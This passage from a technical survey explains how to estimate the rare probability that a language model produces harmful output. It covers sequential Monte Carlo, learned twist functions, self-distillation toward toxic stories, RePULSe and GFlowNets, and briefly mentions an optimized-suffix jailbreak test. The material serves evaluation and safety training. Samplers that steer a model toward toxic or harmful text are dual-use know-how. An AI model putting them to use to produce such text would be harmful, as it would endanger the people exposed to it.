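Resampling can even make the estimate worse. Suppose early tokens affect the chance of the event, but the score ignores them and stays at 1. Resampling then duplicates some particles and drops others at random. After 49 rounds with 100 equally weighted particles, typically only four or five of the original first tokens survive, so the estimate has a larger variance than direct sampling, though it is still unbiased. The effective-sample-size rule prevents this problem because equal weights never trigger resampling.

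Most realistic cases lie in between. Suppose a harmful response has probability 10⁻⁵ and always opens with a certain phrase, which the base model uses in 1% of its responses. After that phrase, the chance of harm is one in a thousand however the response goes on. Direct sampling with 1,000 responses has a relative variance of 100. Sequential Monte Carlo with a score of 1 for the phrase and 0 for anything else keeps the ten or so particles that use the phrase, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and continues. Its relative variance is only about 1.2, because it splits one very rare event into two less rare ones.

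Suppose that, in the same example, the programmer's guess is slightly wrong and a tenth of the harmful responses open differently. If other openings get a score of 0, the estimate is 10% too low on average. A score of 0.001 makes the estimate unbiased again, but only about one run in 11,000 produces a harmful response with a different opening, and the estimate from that run is more than a thousand times too high.

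A better proposal can also help. The obvious choice is to draw tokens in proportion to p(v | s) · ψ(sv), which minimizes the variance of the next weight. Bon and Lee note that this *locally optimal* proposal usually performs well but does not guarantee a lower variance in the final estimate. They describe a small modification that does guarantee it when K is large.

### Steering with programs

Lew and colleagues applied sequential Monte Carlo to constrained generation in a 2023 workshop paper. They started from a flaw in *token masking*, the common practice of giving zero probability to any next token that would break a rule. They asked a LLaMA model to continue "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. Masking allowed the fragments "mortg" and "infl", which do not yet break the rule, but the model then had no natural way to finish the words.

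Suppose the base model begins half its responses with token A and half with token B. The rule permits 10% of the next-token probability after A and 90% after B, and no later violations are possible. Masking still produces A and B equally often, but in the posterior A begins only 10% of responses. Weighting each particle by the permitted share, 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B, corrects this. Resampling then restores the right proportions, and the average weight of 0.5 is the probability that an unconstrained response would obey the rule.

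In Lew and colleagues' system, a user describes the task in a short Python program that draws tokens from the model and states conditions on them. The software runs sequential Monte Carlo on the program. It also stores the model's internal results for shared beginnings of text, so copied particles need little extra computation. Besides word-length rules, the paper demonstrates filling the blanks in a template and *prompt intersection*, which means finding a continuation that is probable after each of several prompts.

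Sequential Monte Carlo takes about as much computation as beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts and discards the rest. But beam search aims to find the single most probable text, and with a large beam it favours short answers. For the prompt "The Fed says", it found the one-word answer "no", the most probable single completion, with a probability of only about 8 in a million. The total probability of the texts that beam search finds is a lower bound on Z, but there is no indication of how far below Z it is.

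For prompt intersection, Lew and colleagues compared two proposals for the same posterior. One draws each token using only the first prompt and accounts for the second prompt in the weights, while the other draws each token using both prompts. Over ten runs at each number of particles, the proposal that used both prompts gave a higher average log Ẑ and visibly better text. The comparison ranks the two proposals but does not show how close either estimate was to the true Z.

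### Cheap and expensive scores

A grammar check is fast enough to test every possible next token, so a system can build it into the proposal. Running a piece of code is too slow for that. Loula and colleagues combine the two by sorting potentials into *efficient* and *expensive* ones. The efficient ones mask tokens before sampling, and the system evaluates the expensive ones only on the tokens it has actually drawn. The incremental weight is then

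w = (base-model probability of all tokens that the grammar allows) · (expensive score after the token / expensive score before it)

The system uses a random approximation to the first factor when even the grammar check is slow on a large vocabulary. The approximation is correct on average, so the estimate stays unbiased.

Loula and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- *Goal inference:* translate a description of a block-stacking goal into a planning language. The expensive check simulates a correct plan and tests whether the final state matches the goal as written so far.
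- *Molecular synthesis:* write a new drug-like molecule in a text notation called SMILES. The check tests whether the partial string can still be a valid molecule.
- *Data science:* write Python code for a stated problem. The check runs the complete statements so far on a test case and looks for errors.
- *Text-to-SQL:* turn a question into a database query. The check makes sure that each column belongs to a table in the query.

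The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, except in data science, where it was a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives accuracy with ten particles or, for molecules, a standard drug-likeness score between 0 and 1. The Python task used no grammar, so several rows don't apply to it.

| Method | Goals | Molecules | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
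| Grammar mask | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Mask and weights | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.40 | 0.21 | – | 0.60 |
| Mask and expensive check | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.58 |
| Mask, check and weights (importance sampling) | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mask, check, weights and resampling (sequential Monte Carlo) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The last two rows differ only in resampling. Resampling helped on three tasks and made no difference on SQL. On molecules, five particles with resampling scored 0.55, compared with 0.39 for fifty without it. On goal inference, ten particles with resampling slightly outperformed fifty without it. Extra particles helped most on this task, where accuracy reached 0.61 with fifty.

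Small models gained the most. A 1-billion-parameter model with the full method scored 0.52 on molecules, four times the score of the unaided 8-billion-parameter model. But the checks provide information that an unaided model lacks, such as whether its code crashes, so part of the gain comes from the checks rather than the sampling.

The overhead on top of masked generation was small. Resampling takes almost no computation, and the slower checks took between 0.3 and 31 milliseconds per token. But using ten particles still requires generating about ten responses.

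Loula and colleagues also tested whether the better methods come closer to the posterior. For one typical problem per task, they estimated log Z minus the reverse KL divergence, using 100 runs of each method. Z is the same for every method on a given problem, so the methods can be ranked without knowing it. The weighted methods came closer to the posterior than the unweighted one in every task, and resampling gave a further significant improvement on the goals and Python tasks.

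This is good evidence that the weights work as intended, but reverse KL is not very sensitive to missing responses. A sampler that misses half of the posterior's probability mass and matches the other half perfectly has a reverse KL of only 0.69. Missing responses can therefore badly distort an estimate of p(S) while barely raising the reverse KL.

### Ensembles and grammar lessons

Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine several models, or one model under several prompts, into a single distribution over texts. The usual shortcut is to combine the next-token probabilities at each step.

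To show what goes wrong, they gave GPT-2 the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and scored 200 completions that should suit both. Multiplying the two prompts' probabilities and renormalizing at each token gave too much probability to bland phrases like "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". They compared the scores with those from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The correlation was 0.96 when they multiplied the probabilities of whole completions and 0.09 when they multiplied token by token.

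Sequential Monte Carlo samples from the whole-text combination. Chan and colleagues run it on bytes instead of tokens so that they can combine models with different vocabularies. They found that combinations that favour agreement between models, such as the product, did consistently better than averaging, and that more particles could improve results further.

In *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) make small models use a particular construction, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing", when talking to a language student. Each construction has two hand-written checks. A quick check runs at every step and reduces a penalty when a cue such as the word "enjoy" appears. A strict check parses the finished text and returns 1 or 0.

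With this steering, a 0.5-billion-parameter model used the target construction in up to 98% of responses, compared with 58% before. The previous best result was 96.3%, from a 70-billion-parameter model with an extra validation step. These percentages come from a language model acting as judge, which agreed with a second judge 94.5% of the time. Larger models can also write the checks, which let McCurdy and colleagues extend the method to hundreds of grammar skills.

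The grammar lessons are closer to the problem of rare harmful outputs than most steering tasks are, because they require something to appear *somewhere* in the text. A rule such as "no word longer than five letters" must hold throughout, so a program can discard a particle as soon as it breaks the rule. But a response that has not yet used "enjoy swimming" still could, so an exact check on partial text would pass every particle until near the end and give no guidance before then. The same is true of a slur or a dangerous instruction. This is why McCurdy and colleagues needed a cue, and why its quality matters so much.

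### Do any of these systems measure a rare probability?

The steering systems are designed to produce good text, and their designers evaluate that text. In the grammar experiments, the target wasn't rare: even the weakest model produced it more than half the time without steering. McCurdy and colleagues also keep only the particle with the highest weight. This is sensible for a tutor, but it gives neither a fair sample from the posterior nor an estimate of Z. Loula and colleagues describe Z as the acceptance rate of direct sampling, but only to explain why direct sampling is slow. Neither they nor Lew and colleagues compare an estimated Z with a known rare-event probability.

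The best test of accuracy comes from a related problem. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of one kind of string and a fixed rule that converts those strings into another kind, such as DNA into amino acids. It estimates the probability that the converted string begins with a given prefix. Many DNA sequences encode the same amino acids, so this probability is a sum over a set of sequences that is often far too large to list.

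Earlier work approximated the sum with a beam search that discarded improbable sequences, which gave a lower bound with an unknown error. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues choose which partial sequences to keep at random, without replacement, and divide each kept sequence's weight by its probability of being chosen, which makes the estimate unbiased. Their estimates matched exact values where those were available. On DNA, the beam search exceeded a five-minute limit at the 13th amino acid, while the new method reached the 200th in about five seconds.

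They also compared it with two versions of sequential Monte Carlo that resample with replacement. Keeping only distinct sequences gave lower variance on encyclopedia text for the same amount of computation, and lower error on DNA with the same maximum number of particles. Lew and colleagues had used a similar scheme for steering, where avoiding duplicates seems to matter less. When Loula and colleagues tried that scheme on SQL, accuracy was 0.61, compared with 0.62 for ordinary resampling, which is well within the margin of error. Duplicates of a good answer do little harm when the goal is to generate text, although they add no information to a probability estimate.

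The probability of a specific sequence of 200 amino acids is far smaller than any in the work on harmful outputs, so rarity alone does not make a probability hard to estimate. In the DNA problem, a program can check after every letter whether the partial sequence still fits the target, which splits the event into many steps that are each fairly likely. No program can make such a check for a harmful response, so the intermediate score has to be either a guess, like the opening phrase in the earlier example, or learned by a network from how responses turn out.

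## Learned twist functions

A *twist function* scores a partial response by estimating the expected final potential if the base model continues from there. Hand-written cues and partial checks are rough twist functions. By 2024, statisticians had used twisted sequential Monte Carlo on other kinds of sequences for over a decade. That year, Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks as twist functions for language models. Their method needs only a potential on finished responses, so nobody has to guess in advance which openings lead to the event.

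### The optimal twist

The best possible twist is the function h from the proof that sequential Monte Carlo is unbiased. For a 0/1 potential, it is the probability that the event will occur after the partial response s, and the proof relied on its one-step recursion:

h(s) = Σ p(v | s) · h(sv), summed over the next token v

If the next token is equally likely to lead to a text with a 2% chance of the event or to one with no chance, the current text has a 1% chance.

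Bayes' rule shows why h is the right score. The probability that a response from the posterior begins with s is

P(begins with s | S) = p(s) · h(s) / p(S)

So if we weight the base model's partial responses by h, we get the openings of the rare responses in their correct proportions. Dividing this expression for sv by the same expression for s gives the posterior's next-token probabilities:

q*(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s)

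The recursion guarantees that these sum to 1. Anyone who knew h could therefore sample the posterior from left to right, one token at a time, and would never produce a miss. The incremental weight of each token would be

w = [p(v | s) / q*(v | s)] · [h(sv) / h(s)] = [h(s) / h(sv)] · [h(sv) / h(s)] = 1

The first token is an exception, because the algorithm gives the empty response a score of 1 instead of its true h. The first weight is p(S) whichever token the sampler draws, and all later weights are 1. All particles therefore have equal weights, and a run with a single particle returns p(S) exactly.

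Using the optimal twist to measure p(S) is circular, because its value at the empty response is p(S). Learning an approximate twist can still be worthwhile, because the importance weights correct its errors. The network only has to be accurate enough to keep those weights from varying much.

The network's scores need to show which of two partial responses is more likely to end in the event, but they don't need to reflect how rare the event is. If the scores for all partial responses of a certain length are too high by the same factor, that factor raises one weight and lowers the next, so it cancels in the product.

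### A three-token example

Suppose a model writes exactly three tokens, each independently "a" with probability 0.1. The event is "aaa", so p(S) = 0.001. The optimal twist is 0.001 for the empty response, 0.01 for "a", 0.1 for "aa" and 1 for "aaa". It is 0 for any text that contains another token.

We can compare direct sampling with two proposals. One picks "a" half the time at each position, and the other uses the optimal twist.

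| Method | Chance of a hit | Weight of a hit | Relative variance per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 0.001 | 1 | 999 |
| "a" half the time | 0.125 | 0.008 | 7 |
| Optimal twist | 1 | 0.001 | 0 |

In the second row, each "a" contributes a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so a hit has a weight of 0.2³ = 0.008. The average squared weight is 0.125 × 0.008² = 8 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing by p(S)², which is 10⁻⁶, and subtracting 1 gives 7. For a relative error of 10%, direct sampling needs 99,900 responses, the second method needs 700 and the optimal twist needs one.

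A twist can also guide resampling while the base model draws the tokens. With 100 particles, about ten draw "a" at the first position. Resampling copies those ten until there are 100 again, and the same happens at the next position. The relative variance of the estimate is 1.09³ − 1, or about 0.30, compared with 9.99 for direct sampling with 100 responses. It is still higher than the 0.07 of the proposal that picks "a" half the time, even though the twist is perfect, because resampling discards about nine in ten of the base model's draws.

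### Sampling with an imperfect twist

A trained network ψ only approximates h, so p(v | s) · ψ(sv) no longer sums to ψ(s) over the next token. The sampler has to normalize it:

q(v | s) = p(v | s) · ψ(sv) / Σ p(u | s) · ψ(su), summed over all tokens u

Zhao and colleagues call this the *twist-induced proposal*. It is the locally optimal proposal that Bon and Lee discuss, with the learned twist as the score. Substituting it into the incremental weight gives

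w = Σ p(u | s) · ψ(su) / ψ(s)

The weight no longer depends on the drawn token v, only on the text before it. Its numerator is the right-hand side of the recursion and its denominator is the left-hand side, so the weight differs from 1 exactly where the twist is inconsistent from one token to the next. Consistency alone does not make a twist good. For example, a score of 1 everywhere satisfies the recursion until the last token, where the true potential enters and nearly every particle turns out not to be the rare kind of text.

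The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the twist network has to score every possible next token. It can do this in a single pass if, like a transformer language model, it outputs one number per vocabulary token. The last token is harder because the true potential usually comes from a separate classifier, which would have to be run on tens of thousands of responses, one for each possible last token. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw the last token using a learned approximation to the potential and multiply the final weight by φ(y)/ψ(y), the true potential divided by the approximation. When the potential is 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, this factor gives every response without the event a weight of zero, even if its earlier twist values were high.

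### Contrastive twist learning

Zhao and colleagues' training method, *contrastive twist learning* (CTL), compares two distributions over partial responses of each length t. One is the posterior's own distribution of openings, σ_t. The other is what the current twist implies:

π_t(s) = p(s) · ψ(s) / C_t

where C_t is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. CTL minimizes the sum of the KL divergences between them:

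loss = Σ KL(σ_t ‖ π_t), summed over lengths t = 1, …, T

Only two parts of each divergence depend on the twist:

KL(σ_t ‖ π_t) = constant − (average of log ψ(s) under σ_t) + log C_t

The gradient of log C_t is the average gradient of log ψ(s) under π_t. Training therefore moves the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ψ(s) under σ_t) − (average of ∇ log ψ(s) under π_t)

The first term raises the scores of partial responses drawn from σ_t, called *positive samples*, and the second lowers the scores of those drawn from π_t, called *negative samples*. When the two distributions match, the terms cancel and training stops.

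In the three-token example, suppose the twist has a separate adjustable value for each text, and every value starts at 1. At length one, all positive samples are "a", but only 10% of the negative samples are. The update raises log ψ("a") in proportion to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and lowers the log ψ values of the other openings by the same total amount. As ψ("a") grows, more of the negative samples are "a", so the updates shrink.

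Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL because it emphasizes coverage. If a sampler scores a family of rare responses too low at an early token, it will drop them, and resampling cannot bring them back. Zhao and colleagues also hoped that fitting each length separately would keep poor learning at early tokens from causing the sampler to drop these responses.

Negative samples are fairly easy to obtain. The sampler draws partial responses from the base model or the twist-induced proposal and weights them towards π_t, which requires only the base model's probabilities and the current twist. Positive samples have to reflect the true potential on complete responses, and Zhao and colleagues describe three sources for them:

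- *Rejection sampling.* For a 0/1 potential, this means drawing responses from the base model and keeping the hits. For a graded potential between 0 and 1, it means keeping each response with a probability equal to its potential. The kept responses are exact posterior samples.
- *Simulated conditions.* If the task is to write text that leads into a given continuation, one can generate a long text, cut it in two and treat the second half as the given continuation. The first half is then an exact posterior sample for that condition.
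- *Approximate sampling.* The current twist guides a batch of K complete responses, and the trainer weights them by the true potential and normalizes the weights. These samples are biased, but they improve as the twist does.

The first t tokens of each complete response are a sample from σ_t, so each response supplies a positive sample at every length. Simulating conditions does not help with a fixed rare event, because a simulated condition such as "the response is harmful" would be true only as often as the event itself occurs.

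### Soft Q-learning, SIXO and FUDGE

Three earlier losses can train the same network. They differ in which property of h they fit.

*Soft Q-learning*, a method from reinforcement learning, trains ψ to satisfy the recursion. It penalizes the squared difference between log ψ(s) and the logarithm of Σ p(v | s) · ψ(sv), and at the last token it compares log ψ with log φ. The partial responses used for training can come from any source. But the true potential enters only at the end of the text, so training has to pass its effect back to earlier tokens one step at a time. A strict 0/1 potential is also a problem, because log φ is minus infinity when φ is zero.

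*SIXO* trains a classifier to distinguish openings of posterior samples from openings of ordinary base-model responses. The best classifier recovers the ratio between the two distributions, which by Bayes' rule is h(s)/p(S). SIXO therefore learns the optimal twist up to a constant, which is enough for the sampler. It draws exact negative samples directly from the base model, whereas CTL has to approximate its negative samples.

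*FUDGE* learns h directly. It has the base model finish a partial response, labels the result as a hit or a miss, and trains the network to predict the label. This is ordinary binary classification with unbiased labels. But for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, a network that predicts 10⁻⁵ for every text has a very low average loss, yet is useless as a guide.

| Loss | What the twist has to match | Where the information about the event comes from |
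|---|---|---|
| CTL | The posterior's distribution of openings | Posterior samples, exact or approximate |
| Soft Q-learning | The recursion from each token to the next | The potential of finished responses |
| SIXO | The ratio of posterior openings to base-model openings | Posterior samples, exact or approximate |
| FUDGE | The outcome when the base model continues | Hits among those continuations |

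### The 2024 experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested these losses on models that were small even by 2024 standards. For two of the three tasks, they used a 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, trained on simple children's stories, with the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a".

Their first experiment is the closest to rare-event estimation. It targeted stories that a toxicity classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could require hundreds of thousands of stories to find one exact posterior sample. They trained the twist with CTL on approximate positive samples, then compared four samplers at different values of K, the number of responses or particles.

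Importance sampling with the base model as proposal generally found no hits. Adding resampling with the learned twist gave accurate estimates of log Z, but only with many particles. The twist-induced proposal reached the same accuracy with orders of magnitude fewer particles, with or without resampling. As in the three-token example, a good proposal left little for resampling to correct. Most of the benefit therefore came from the learned proposal, which any importance sampler could use.

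The other experiments measured how closely single responses from each proposal matched the posterior. For toxic stories, the potential was now the classifier's probability of toxicity, which gives a smoother training signal than a threshold. For sentiment, GPT-2 Medium continued the prompt "I bought this", and the potential was a classifier's probability that the review was one-star. For infilling, the story model had to write 15 tokens that led into a given 10-token continuation, with results averaged over 2,000 continuations.

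The comparison included two methods that fine-tune a whole model to serve as the proposal instead of learning a twist. *Distributional policy gradient* (DPG) minimizes forward KL, and *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, minimizes reverse KL. Each cell gives forward KL, then reverse KL, and lower is better.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
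|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 1.07 / 1.11 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 8.87 / 23.93 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.42 / 1.52 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 14.96 / 31.35 |
| SIXO | 1.98 / 1.71 | 0.59 / 0.73 | 7.43 / 20.34 |
| FUDGE | 2.00 / 3.24 | 0.77 / 1.01 | 19.85 / 60.93 |
| DPG | 1.12 / 1.09 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 4.90 / 13.27 |
| PPO | 1.32 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 1.04 | 14.07 / 19.37 |

CTL was the best twist loss on the first two tasks. On toxic stories, its lead over DPG in forward KL was about as large as the reported uncertainty. PPO had the lowest reverse KL on that task but a clearly higher forward KL, as expected from its training objective.

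The ranking changed when exact posterior samples were available. The methods learned from approximate samples on the first two tasks, but on infilling, simulated conditions supplied exact ones, and DPG had about half the divergence of CTL in both directions. Zhao and colleagues concluded that DPG may be preferable with exact samples and CTL with approximate ones. Xun and colleagues conclude from the same paper that fine-tuning a model on exact samples did as well as CTL or better, and that CTL seemed more efficient only because it learned from a graded score.

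The toxicity results in the table also come from a potential that does not target very rare text. Kim, Nam and Lee later used the same story model, prompt and kind of potential, and rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories. Exact samples from that target had an average toxicity of only 0.38, so a sampler could match the target perfectly and still produce many non-toxic stories.

The method did less well in a later test. Xun and colleagues gave CTL only yes-or-no labels and found it no more efficient than fine-tuning on exact hits.

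### The cold start

With any of the four losses, a twist function can learn about the event only after some response reaches it. If the event has probability 10⁻⁵ and each batch contains 1,000 responses from the base model, 99% of batches contain no hit. Every importance weight in such a batch is zero, so CTL and SIXO have no positive samples. FUDGE trains only on misses, and soft Q-learning can only propagate information about misses back to earlier parts of the text.

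By the time direct sampling has produced a hundred hits, it has measured p(S) to within about 10%. So for a single prompt and a single event, a twist saves computation only if it can be trained on fewer hits or on something other than hits.

When a batch contains only one hit, self-normalization gives it all the weight, and the twist moves towards that response. The next batches then contain more responses like it and hardly any other kinds of hit. If the event has two families of responses, a twist trained on its own samples may learn only the family it found first. Most estimates are then too low, as in the two-family example of importance sampling.

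A graded potential avoids the first difficulty. If the classifier gives one harmless story a toxicity of 0.001 and another 0.01, the second gets ten times the weight, so the twist can begin to learn before any toxic story appears. The evaluator can then switch to the 0/1 potential in the last weight, because the estimate is unbiased for any twist that is never zero. Whether the training helps depends on whether the mildly toxic stories resemble the very toxic ones.

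### Self-distillation

In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) change the model instead. They raise the toxicity score to the power β, so a larger β concentrates the target on highly toxic stories. At β = 10, exact samples have an average toxicity of 0.913, compared with 0.010 for the base model, and rejection sampling accepts 0.06% of stories.

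A second obstacle is the size of the twist network. The sampler has to evaluate the twist at every token for every particle, so Kim and colleagues use a small one, and a small network may be unable to express a twist that has to lift very improbable text. Their solution is to let the language model take over part of the work:

1. Train a twist for the original model with CTL.
2. Generate stories by twisted sequential Monte Carlo and fine-tune the model on them.
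3. Train a new twist for the fine-tuned model, then return to step 2.

The fine-tuned model produces toxic stories more often, so the next twist has more positive samples and less left to correct. Without an adjustment, though, the target would drift with the model. Kim and colleagues prevent this by giving model number m the potential

φ_m(y) = p(y) · φ(y) / p_m(y)

where p is the original model and p_m the fine-tuned one. Multiplying φ_m by p_m restores p(y) · φ(y), so every generation aims at the original posterior.

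Training used 100 particles and testing used 50. Over two rounds, the samples moved closer to the target in both toxicity and variety, and they came closer than samples from DPO and GRPO, two common fine-tuning methods. Later generations needed fewer particles to reach a given toxicity.

The forward KL from the target to the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.971 to 7.030 in the first round, and then to 7.016. The paper's other figures suggest that these values are high. For the unmodified base model, the same divergence equals the average of log φ over target samples minus log Z. Given an acceptance rate of 0.06% and an average toxicity of 0.913, this is at most about 6.6, which is below all three values. If the figures use natural logarithms and stories of the same length, the trained proposals covered the target less well than the base model did. The stories in the toxicity tests came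 from the full algorithm, in which resampling can make up for a poor proposal.

Kim and colleagues did not estimate a rare probability, so self-distillation has better support for generating toxic stories than for measuring how often the original model writes them. Their method also relies on the graded score for its first twist, so it would not start on a yes-or-no event that never appears in the first batches.

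### Rising thresholds and reversed paths

According to Xun and colleagues, Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, another 2026 method, trains CTL towards samples with progressively higher classifier scores. This resembles GA-AMLS, which approaches a rare token through a series of easier thresholds, except that each stage here trains a sampler for the next.

An idealized case shows the potential saving. Suppose the event has probability 10⁻⁵ and is the last of five thresholds, each reached by a tenth of the responses that reach the previous one. A batch of 1,000 base-model responses contains about a hundred positive samples for the first threshold. If the twist learns them well, the next batch contains about a hundred for the second, and so on up to the fifth. Five batches of 1,000 would then replace the ten million responses that direct sampling needs for a hundred hits.

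The idealization fails when responses that score just below the event's threshold differ in kind from those that reach it. For example, a story can score slightly higher because it mentions a fight but reach the top of the scale only by using a slur. A twist that has learned to favor fights is then a poor guide to slurs and may have made them harder to find. The method also has no intermediate scores to use when the judge answers only yes or no, which is why Xun and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. They add that the paper introducing the method evaluates the sampler mainly by the error of its probability estimates, not by its distance from the posterior.

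Outside language models, Fan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, avoid the search for hits altogether. They study reversible random processes, which in equilibrium are equally likely to follow a path forwards or backwards. They want the probability that such a process goes from a set A to a rare set B within a fixed time. Simulations that start in A almost never reach B, so Fan and colleagues start in B and keep the runs that return to A. Reversed, these runs are exact samples of the rare paths. The number of samples depends on how often runs from B return to A, which can be far more common than reaching B from A.

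Fan and colleagues train both a proposal and a twist on these reversed paths. Resampling with the learned twist was necessary for a small molecule, alanine tripeptide, unlike in the toxic-story experiment. Their method needed less computation per query than adaptive multilevel splitting when the starting sets were narrowly defined.

Text generation has no equivalent reversal. A language model only adds tokens, and it provides no way to work back from harmful responses to the prompt with the right probabilities. A person can write a harmful response as a starting point, but it is not a draw from the model's posterior. At best, it gives the twist a first positive example of unknown relevance.

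### Training undesirable outputs away

The same tools can also help remove rare outputs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness of reinforcement learning. Standard training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples it, so as the model improves and samples fewer bad responses, the training signal for removing the rest disappears.

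Their method, RePULSe, trains two models together. One is the language model being improved. The other is a proposal that learns to produce the bad responses that the first model is still most likely to give. Its target is

σ(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−β · r(y))

where r is the score from a reward model, a network trained to rate responses. At each step, RePULSe applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the main model's own responses. It also draws responses from the proposal, gives them self-normalized importance weights and lowers the main model's probability of producing them. The proposal learns through a modified version of CTL. There is no resampling during generation, so RePULSe uses twist learning without full sequential Monte Carlo.

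In the clearest test, DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens. An output was bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. The test was small enough for the researchers to compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly, without sampling. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

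They then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. The smaller model had 135 million parameters and generated up to 20 tokens, and the larger was a 1-billion-parameter Llama that generated up to 100. RePULSe needs about twice the computation per step, so they gave every method the same number of samples, and RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad outputs for both models, over ten training runs of the smaller and five of the larger. For the smaller model, the gain appeared only where bad outputs were already less frequent.

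RePULSe also appeared to lower the success rate of an automated attack that appends an optimized ten-token suffix to a harmful prompt. That test used only ten prompts, and an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses fell below the reward threshold.

RePULSe's advantage depends on training the main model for long enough. Training took longer to converge when the penalty for departing from the original model was weaker. In those runs, RePULSe could beat the other methods after two passes through the data, but its results were far behind what they achieved after four. The method also leaves the developer with a second model that has learned to produce harmful text, which would be dangerous if someone stole or released a capable version.

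RePULSe also has the cold-start problem. In limited tests, it performed worse when Zhao and colleagues replaced the graded target with a threshold on the reward. They suspect this is partly because a threshold gives no learning signal when no sample meets it. They also expect more difficulty when the starting model is well trained, because its bad outputs may be too rare for the proposal to learn from.

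They evaluated the finished chat models by sampling responses directly and counting the bad ones. They drew 50,000 responses from each trained copy of the smaller model and 10,000 from each copy of the larger one. Both samples are too small to measure a rate of one in a million.

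## GFlowNets and other trained or steered samplers

A learned twist is separate from the base model, and the sampler has to run it for every particle at every token. An evaluator can instead train a copy of the language model to generate the rare responses by itself. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each response takes about as much as one from the base model. Statisticians call this *amortized inference*, because the compute used for training is spread over every later use.

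Whether training a sampler saves compute depends on how rare the event is and how many estimates the sampler can be used for. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 100,000 responses, and the trained sampler then needs 1,000 responses for a relative error of 10%. For an event of probability 10⁻⁵, direct sampling needs ten million responses for the same error, so training saves compute from the first estimate. For an event of probability 10⁻³, direct sampling needs only 100,000, so training saves nothing on a single prompt. If the same sampler works for a thousand prompts, however, training adds the equivalent of only 100 responses per prompt.

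### Flows that balance

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises reward, which doesn't train a model to produce equally good outputs equally often. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models with the GFlowNet objective. In one test, they prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. Reinforcement learning with PPO taught the model to give valid numbers, but every valid number earned the same reward, so the model still favoured some of them. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's answers and a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

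Sampling the posterior requires the reward R(y) = p(y) · φ(y), the base model's probability times the potential. The *flow* F(s) of a partial response s is the total reward of all complete responses that begin with s. The flow of the empty response is therefore Z, and the flow of a complete response is its reward. F(s) equals p(s) · h(s), the probability of s times its optimal twist, so flows and twists contain much the same information.

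Suppose a model writes three tokens, each "a" with probability 0.1 and "b" otherwise, and the event is at least two a's. The event has probability 0.028, of which responses that begin with "a" contribute 0.019 and responses that begin with "b" contribute 0.009. A posterior sampler should begin with "a" in 0.019/0.028 = 68% of its responses, compared with 10% for the base model.

In a real model nobody knows the flows, so training has to learn F and the sampler q together. It does so by enforcing a condition called *subtrajectory balance* on every stretch of a response. Write s_i for the first i tokens, and q(s_j | s_i) for the probability that the sampler, having written s_i, goes on to write s_j. The condition is

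F(s_i) · q(s_j | s_i) = F(s_j), for all i < j

and the loss measures how far the two sides are apart:

loss = Σ [ln F(s_i) + ln q(s_j | s_i) − ln F(s_j)]², summed over all i < j

If the condition holds exactly, the sampler is correct. Take the stretch that runs from the empty response to a complete response y. The condition becomes

F(empty) · q(y) = R(y)

so q(y) is proportional to the reward. Now add up both sides over all complete responses. The probabilities q(y) sum to 1, which leaves F(empty) = Σ R(y) = Z. For a 0/1 potential, the sampler is then the posterior, and the flow at the empty response is p(S).

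This proof uses only the longest stretch. The shorter ones help with training because they locate more precisely where in a response the flows and the sampler do not match.

Hu and colleagues simplify the loss for texts that may stop after any token. Stopping at s produces a complete response, so F(s) · q(stop | s) = R(s). They replace F(s) with R(s)/q(stop | s) throughout, so they don't need to learn F separately. In principle, Z is then the reward of an empty response divided by the probability that the sampler stops immediately. This fails for a harmful event, because an empty response is harmless and both numbers should be zero. Measuring the probability of such an event requires the version with a separate F.

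The loss can be zero on all responses at once, so training can use responses from any source that gives every response a nonzero probability. Hu and colleagues combine responses from the current sampler, both at its usual temperature and at others, with a store of earlier responses. The store is useful for rare events because a hit found once can be used in many updates.

### Two ways to obtain a probability

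The trained flow gives an immediate estimate of Z, since F(empty) should equal Z. Alternatively, an evaluator can freeze the sampler, draw new responses from it and average their importance weights, R(y)/q(y). The two estimates agree when training is perfect, because every response the sampler can produce then has a weight of Z.

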